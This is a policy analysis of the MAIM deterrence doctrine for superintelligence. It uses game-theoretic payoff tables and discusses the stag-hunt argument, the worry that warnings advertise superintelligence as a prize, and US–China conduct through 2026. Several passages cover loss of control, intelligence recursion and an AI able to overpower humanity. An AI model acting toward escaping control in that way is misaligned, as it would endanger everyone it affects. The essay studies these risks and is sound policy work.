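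Assuming an infinite payoff does not establish that either. Any chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value, so a one-in-a-million project would be as attractive as a nearly certain one, and a government would not care whether its datacentres survived. The critic also allows that superintelligence might kill everyone. If that loss were infinite too, the expected value of racing would be undefined. With any finite prize, the probability of sabotage needed to deter a state stays below 100% as long as the state would be worse off racing and being attacked than abstaining.

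The critic's game also leaves out the order of events. MAIM is a promise to respond, so the rival acts after it sees what the builder has done. If the rival would rather attack than allow a recursion, and the builder knows this and expects the attack to succeed often enough, the builder does better by abstaining. The rival then has nothing to attack. Neither can gain by changing its plan, so restraint on both sides is a stable equilibrium.

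The conditions are demanding, though, and the critic's other objections are stronger here. Sabotage is less certain than nuclear retaliation, it may only delay a project, and which projects count as "destabilising" is partly a matter of opinion. Each of these lowers either the builder's estimate of the chance of a successful attack or the damage it expects from one. They make the equilibrium easy to upset, though they do not show that MAIM must fail.

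Formal models of the race give different results because they use different payoffs. In RAND's study of a possible prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on whether each state chooses to accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the basic version the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse.

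Repeated rounds can often sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player can later punish the other for cheating. A race to superintelligence may be different because the winner might never face punishment. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals. The model partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues' description, since states sabotage each other in equilibrium. But a successful deterrent is supposed to keep the threatened sabotage from happening.

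### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma altogether. They were criticizing the case for an American Manhattan Project, three months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper. They accept two of its assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should not want to race.

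If superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is complete. The project could avoid this risk only if rivals did not understand superintelligence, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they could win themselves. If rivals did not understand superintelligence, there would be no reason to race them. Such a large project is unlikely to hide its progress, and rivals would think they could win only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. A decisive advantage also probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which is when it is hardest to control. Even if the builder keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too. They could stage a coup, and the United States might lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

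*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to winning but neither wants to abstain alone. With the paper's numbers, each state's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival abstains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *x* is the chance that the rival abstains, abstaining is worth 10*x* and racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*). Abstaining is better when *x* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because so little trust is needed, Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. The stag hunt in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* has the same numbers except that mutual restraint is worth 3, and each state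 needs to be more than 50% sure that the other will abstain.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it knew its rival would not, whereas in a trust dilemma it would hold back. In the earlier model, a state that knew its rival would not race would still do so whenever *V* is greater than −*d*. With *d* at 10, this is true until the chance of losing control reaches 10%. An official who puts the chance at 5% is therefore in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at 15% is in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman write that any non-negligible chance of war, lost control or political upheaval would make both states prefer restraint. This claim is too strong, because a government might accept a small risk for a large gain. But they count war and the loss of democracy as well as uncontrolled AI, and even an official who is fairly confident about control could plausibly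 put the combined chance above 10%.

Fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence even if it also fears the technology. In one example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10% risk of disaster. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5%, the United States would hold back, even though it would still see a 10% risk in building its own.

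MAIM is meant to reduce the second risk by force. Even the official who puts the chance of losing control at 5% prefers restraint when the chance of the harsh attack is 60%, provided the rival is also holding back. For governments that do not much fear their own AI, the threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, whereas Katzke and Futerman's argument gives them little reason to hold back. The threat does not remove the other equilibrium, in which both states race. If the rival is racing and abstaining has a payoff of −30, racing is the better choice at −15, unless the state can stop the rival by sabotage.

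Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement because the prospect of war might be enough to make states comply. They therefore rely on the same danger that MAIM tries to turn into a system of deterrence, although they would prefer that no state had to threaten another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

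### What MAIM adds to a race

Hendrycks and Khoja usually reply that such dangers come from the race, not from MAIM. *The Manhattan Trap* is good evidence for this, because it concluded that a race gives states reason to attack preventively before anyone had proposed MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, whether or not governments adopt a doctrine of sabotage.

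But a doctrine can make an existing danger larger or smaller. Suppose that without MAIM there is a 90% chance that a state will race, and a 20% chance that its rival will then attack and disable the project. The chance of a successful attack is 18%, and the chance of a race that nobody stops is 72%. If MAIM raises the rival's chance of attacking successfully from 20% to 60%, the chance that the state races must fall from 90% to 30% to keep the chance of a successful attack at 18%. If it falls only to 50%, the chance of a successful attack rises to 30%, but the chance of a race that nobody stops falls to 20%. Someone could reasonably accept or reject that trade-off, depending on whether they mainly fear superintelligence or war.

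Parts of MAIM reduce the danger. A clear escalation ladder makes misunderstandings less likely, and states may use milder methods in place of worse ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A workable form of sabotage gives such a state an alternative to war.

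MAIM differs from other proposals in openly threatening sabotage and in advising states to build the means to carry it out while staying vulnerable to sabotage by rivals. These elements also give states new reasons to hide their AI projects and speed them up. MAIM's other measures, such as remote datacentres and inspections, would be just as useful under Mazarr's programme or a treaty.

MAIM may also prolong the dangerous period. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, sees the danger in the long, ambiguous run-up to AGI and suggests that going faster could help stability. Her point counts against a strategy that hopes to hold off superintelligence "for some years", since each extra year brings another chance of a false alarm. But going faster would also leave less time to learn how to control superintelligence, so her argument is persuasive only to people who think the standoff is the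 greater danger.

The threat of sabotage is most likely to deter a government that doubts it can control superintelligence, can keep most of the benefits of ordinary AI, and believes its rival will hold back too. A government that trusts its engineers and expects its rival to cheat has much less reason to stop, and could instead move its research somewhere harder to find.

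## Does the deterrence argument present superintelligence as a prize worth racing for?

Supporters of MAIM have to describe superintelligence as a very large prize, and the size of the prize matters to a government deciding whether to race. China would hardly risk sabotaging a nuclear power's project over a modest military lead. To explain why it might take that risk, supporters must tell officials that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could dominate all others. American officials who hear this learn why China would fear an American project, but also what the United States might gain from one.

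According to the resulting criticism, MAIM needs officials to believe that controlled superintelligence brings total dominance. An official who accepts this but rejects the claim that rivals would stop the project would take the warning as a reason to race. This is the prize reading, the conclusion that anything so powerful is worth getting first.

Officials can easily accept that superintelligence would bring dominance without accepting that rivals would sabotage a project to build it. Most have to rely on experts for forecasts about the technology, but they have their own opinions about spies, missiles and foreign leaders. One official might think that Chinese spies would miss the project, that Chinese leaders would never risk nuclear war, or that a datacentre under a mountain would survive an attack. Another might suspect that China is hiding a project of its own, so that American restraint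 would achieve nothing. None of these doubts is foolish, and even Delaney, who takes MAIM seriously, is far from sure that a frightened China would attack.

### Who has made this criticism

Several critics have made parts of the criticism that Hendrycks and colleagues advertise superintelligence as a prize. The LessWrong critic who wrote of an infinite "jackpot" thought the prospect of ultimate power would drive states to take reckless risks, but accused Hendrycks and colleagues of underrating the lure of superintelligence, not of advertising it.

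One advocate of slowing AI development argues in an online essay that MAIM is one of a group of fragile arguments for restraint, including one the writer helped develop. These arguments require a government to take the idea of a decisive advantage seriously. If it does but is not convinced by the threat of sabotage, slowing down will look like a terrible mistake. The writer most fears a half-persuaded government, because a government that has never thought about superintelligence has no reason to race for it, and one that fully understands the danger has a reason to stop.

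Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could prevent the attack, so speed is a defence against MAIM. In Delaney's review, the "alluring possibility" of a decisive advantage is one reason the United States might risk war instead of backing down. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, the enormous first-mover advantage from AGI turns the nuclear stalemate "into a sprint", in which each government would launch an unsafe system to prevent the other from launching first.

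*Against racing to AGI* argues that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". They must think that their rivals regard advanced AI either as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. The paper's main concern is that a leader might never come to believe this, while the prize criticism is that a leader might take away only the idea that advanced AI could bring dominance.

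The same paper lists four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who has that control, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. MAIM's supporters accept something close to the first three, though the paper does not make that comparison. It treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because mutual threats slow both sides down. But an official who accepts MAIM's account of the stakes could arrive at the case for racing just by believing that China is racing and doubting the threat of sabotage.

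These critics show how the argument could backfire, but none of them gives an example of an official it has persuaded to support a race.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize

Some passages in *Superintelligence Strategy* do make superintelligence sound like a magnificent prize. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country with sole possession of it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Readers will draw different conclusions from this depending on which side they expect to be on. The West's lead in AI chips gives an American official some reason to expect to be on the conquering side.

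*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an intelligence recursion is a "powerful lure". Officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. The paper compares this attitude to "Better dead than Red", a slogan of Cold War Americans who would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism.

Their contrasting example is Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. Some of the project's scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance had been above three in a million, and calculations put the real risk lower. He later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. This reverses the slogan, and Compton held this view while he believed that Germany might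 get the bomb first.

An official who accepts up to a 10% chance of losing control is treating the disaster as nine times as bad as winning is good. Compton's limit implies that it is more than 330,000 times as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay close to Compton's limit, but their description of dominance makes winning look more valuable, which lowers this ratio and raises the risk that officials would accept.

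The paper argues against a bid for monopoly, so a careful reader would not take it as an invitation to race. But officials often read a summary or hear a briefing instead, and the danger from a rival is easier to convey that way than the danger of losing control. They might remember only the passage about the Conquistadors, which makes racing attractive.

### What a larger prize does to the threat

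In the previous section's model, a larger prize makes the threat of sabotage much less effective. The table shows how likely an attack must be for the threat to deter. It keeps the loss from losing control at 1,000, the loss from a successful attack (*m*) at 10, and the loss from abstaining (*d*) at 0.

| Gain from winning (*W*) | 5% chance of losing control | 10% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
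| 100 | 82% | No threat needed |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% |

Raising the chance of losing control from 5% to 10% stops the race by itself in the first row but makes almost no difference in the second. Officials who value victory at 1,000 would hold back without a threat only if they put the chance of losing control above 50%.

A message that raises both fears can therefore fail to discourage racing. Suppose a briefing persuades an official that the chance of losing control is 10%, not 5%. If it also raises the official's estimate of the prize from 100 to 112, racing is still worth more than nothing. If the estimate rises to about 161, the official is as keen to race as before the briefing.

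The fear of being dominated makes this worse, because the official will assume that the rival shares it and has the same reason to race. If holding back seems likely to let China win, the official may race even when a mild attack is certain to follow.

Assuming a mild attack favors the critics' case, though. If the official expects defiance to end in a major war, *m* might be 10,000. With *d* still at zero, *W* at 1,000 and a 5% chance of losing control, a chance of attack above about 8% would be enough to deter the official. The message may also make an attack seem more likely, since a China that expected to be dominated would have more reason to act. The effect on an official therefore depends on which estimate rises most, and the model cannot show which, because that depends on how people respond to warnings.

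*Against racing to AGI* uses a simpler model in which the outcome again depends on the size of the prize. In its first version, racing alone is worth 4 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 3, and each state does better by racing whatever the other does. When doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the 4 to a 3, racing is no longer always better. Only the order of the numbers matters, but if the model is right, persuading governments that the prize is smaller than they think could discourage racing. MAIM's supporters can hardly make that case, because MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, and China would have less reason to sabotage anyone if it believed this too.

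### Did officials already believe in the prize?

Hendrycks and Khoja do not name this criticism, but their essay replies to it. They argue that most of the leading AI companies already plan for a recursion and that many American security analysts already understand what is at stake. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI on what it would mean to do a decade of research in a year or a month. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission on China argued for a race in 2024, months before the paper came out.

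If officials already value the prize at 1,000, MAIM's supporters do no harm by mentioning it. The only new information they give officials is that rivals will attack and that the builder may lose control. If they stayed silent, officials would still hear about the race from people who want to win it.

This is a good reply for the general idea that AI leadership matters, but that idea is much vaguer than the belief that superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent. A minister who believes AI leadership matters may be thinking mainly of exports, drones and technical standards. According to Mazarr, neither government seems to expect a sudden moment of decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect norms to change as national security experts "grasp the alarming implications", which suggests that many have yet to do so.

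Rivals have a strong motive for sabotage only if their officials believe that superintelligence would bring total dominance. If they already believe this, explaining MAIM does little extra harm. If they don't, persuading them also means telling them that superintelligence is a prize. Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race to make China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence. Such a campaign could give Chinese leaders a reason to threaten American projects or to start their own.

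*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it. They are also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Persuading them that superintelligence is possible could therefore raise the risk of war without leading them to guard against loss of control.

### Can a prize that nobody can take still tempt?

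The other main reply is that MAIM describes superintelligence as a prize in order to argue that nobody can win it, because rivals would sabotage any attempt. Describing the prize does not encourage states to race for it, provided that the threat of sabotage is highly credible.

During the Cold War, a surprise attack that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons would have brought something like total dominance. Strategists discussed this prize openly for decades, and deterrence still held. Neither superpower tried such an attack, because each expected enough of the other's missiles to survive. But deterrence did not remove the temptation completely. Mazarr notes that both sides toyed with forces that could strike first. They did so even though they would have lost their cities if an attack had failed, whereas a government whose bid for superintelligence failed might lose only its datacentres.

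How well the reply works therefore depends on how well sabotage would work. At present, rivals might fail to find a project, mistake it for a cloud service, or delay it by only a few months. A government told that superintelligence brings dominance could reasonably conclude from these difficulties that the prize is real and the deterrent is weak, and it might then race in secret. Delaney allows for this when he writes that if the United States expected China to attack, and expected to back down afterwards, it might do best not to race, or at least not to race "visibly".

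People who believe in the prize do not always race for it. Amodei held that a lead in AI could become permanent, yet in September 2026 he called on his own industry to slow down. According to Common Dreams, one of his two reasons was that AI at Anthropic was increasingly helping to develop its successors. The prospect of such recursion had once been part of his case for staying ahead. MAIM's supporters hope for roughly this change of mind in governments, but Amodei reached it while watching the technology improve inside his own company, and he did not give the threat of a Chinese attack as his reason.

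### Would a warning about loss of control alone work better?

One remedy is to leave dominance out of the argument. If officials heard only that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, they would raise their estimate of the danger but might not change their estimate of the prize. In the case shown in the table's first row, that would be enough to stop the race.

Warnings about losing control of a superintelligence can also make it more attractive, because they imply that it would be powerful. An AI that could defeat all of humanity could presumably defeat China if someone could direct it. Officials may therefore conclude that they should hire better engineers to control it. Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly when he treated the risk of losing control as a reason to build a comfortable lead.

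Warnings about superintelligence also seem to have encouraged companies to build it. Yudkowsky has warned about uncontrolled superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, and wanted nobody to build it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, and his account does not prove that the warnings caused the race, but he was well placed to know why OpenAI began.

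A warning avoids the problem only if its message is that there is no prize, at least for now, because whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. MIRI makes this claim, and an official who accepts it has no reason to race. Kluth recommends a similar message when he writes that an uncontrolled AI contest "cannot be won, and must never be fought", nearly the same words that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on about nuclear war in 1985. MAIM, by contrast, is based on the assumption that someone could win unless others intervene.

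The stronger claim is harder to believe, however. People who think control is probably achievable, including many who build AI, will reject it. It also drops the half of MAIM's argument that appeals to officials who worry about China but very little about AI itself. If those officials reject the warning about control, the claim gives them no other reason not to race.

The reaction to events in September 2026 suggests that this is a real problem. Within about a week, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the laboratories were racing towards a superintelligence that would improve independently of humans, and Amodei published his call to slow down. Common Dreams reports that Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and datacentres that he thought only China was happy about. The warning was largely about control and did not mention dominance, but he treated it as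 a threat to the American lead.

Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race is self-defeating starts from the same premise as MAIM, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. It carries a similar risk, because a reader can accept that premise and ignore the rest. But it also gives officials a reason not to race even if no rival ever attacks, which is that winning might be a disaster for their own country.

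### What governments have done since 2025

The American government has talked about AI as a race. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". According to Common Dreams, David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, said the country had to win to remain the leading economic and military power.

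However, the race in the plan is mostly a contest for markets and influence. The plan says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Many of its more than 90 measures concern areas such as datacentres, exports and government use of AI, and it also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A competition for market share has no permanent winner. *Against racing to AGI* says in a footnote that nobody speaks of a GDP race because a race needs a finish line, and that a decisive advantage would provide one.

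In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build a platform on which AI can use the government's scientific data and computers to speed up research. The order describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the task's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Common Dreams complains that Trump adopted the Manhattan Project "as a program, not as a warning". But the mission is much more modest than the comparison suggests, and it is not the race to AGI that the congressional commission had recommended.

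Trump's own words come closest to the prize reading. On 13 September 2026, a reporter at his golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules. He replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He added that negative people were raising things that would never happen. In the model's terms, he put the chance of losing control at about zero. With *W* at 100 and *d* at zero, deterring him would take a 91% chance of a successful attack. Nothing in his reported answer suggests that he was thinking about sabotage.

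Yet later that month his government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence with China. A government that cared only about winning would have little use for either. Washington may have wanted to reassure Beijing, learn what Beijing was doing, or prepare for an accident that neither side could manage alone. But talking requires little sacrifice while the companies carry on building, so the dialogue is weak evidence that Washington has given up the race.

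China's behaviour fits less well with the idea that superintelligence is a prize worth racing for. In July 2025 *Against racing to AGI* denied that any race to AGI was under way, noting that governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models had open weights. It cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and found little in China's public statements or investments to suggest that it was racing. In October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, Americans' repeated claims that China is already racing might lead it to start, which *Against racing to AGI* calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

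It is harder to judge how officials have received MAIM itself. Hendrycks and Khoja write that many American analysts know the observations it is based on, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert to them. That assumption is sensible for a military planner, but it is not evidence of what Chinese officials think of the doctrine. An analyst can also understand that superintelligence might be decisive without accepting that each side should leave its projects open to sabotage. Mazarr's account of both governments suggests that MAIM does not yet guide their policy.

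### Why this conduct does not show the paper's effect

US officials were using the language of a race before MAIM was proposed. In January 2025, six weeks before Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper, an executive order made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission later continued this existing policy.

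Officials also had many other reasons to talk about winning. AI companies had used the race with China to argue against rules they disliked. *Against racing to AGI* recounts, for example, that OpenAI had warned that restrictions on copyrighted material would harm America's chances. The release of DeepSeek-R1 had alarmed Washington only weeks before MAIM appeared. With so many other influences, Trump's slogan cannot show whether the paper made him slightly keener to race, slightly less keen, or neither. For the same reason, MAIM's supporters cannot credit the paper with the dialogue with China.

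A randomised experiment could isolate the effect of the message. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read one of four texts: the full case for MAIM, only its claims about dominance, only a warning about loss of control, or a text on an unrelated subject. Participants would then say whether they supported a national project to build superintelligence, and estimate the gain from winning, the chance of losing control and the chance of sabotage. If the full case raised the estimated gain much more than the estimated chances of losing control and of sabotage, and support for a project also rose, that would be direct evidence for the critics' view.

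Such a study would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 40%. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many security officials. They might have to settle for former officials, military officers and congressional staff, and look only for large effects.

War games could test behaviour as well as opinions. Organisers could brief some teams on MAIM and others on loss of control, then count how many in each group started a secret project, attacked a rival or asked for inspections. Each game yields only one result per team, so a convincing study would need dozens of games.

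Neither method would show what happened inside a real government. Historians would need briefing papers, successive policy drafts and interviews with the people who wrote them. An American memo that cited what the paper says about dominance but left out its warning about sabotage would be strong evidence for the prize criticism, and one that recommended against a project because China might attack it would be equally strong evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues. For China, the natural starting points would be military journals and the publications of state research institutes.
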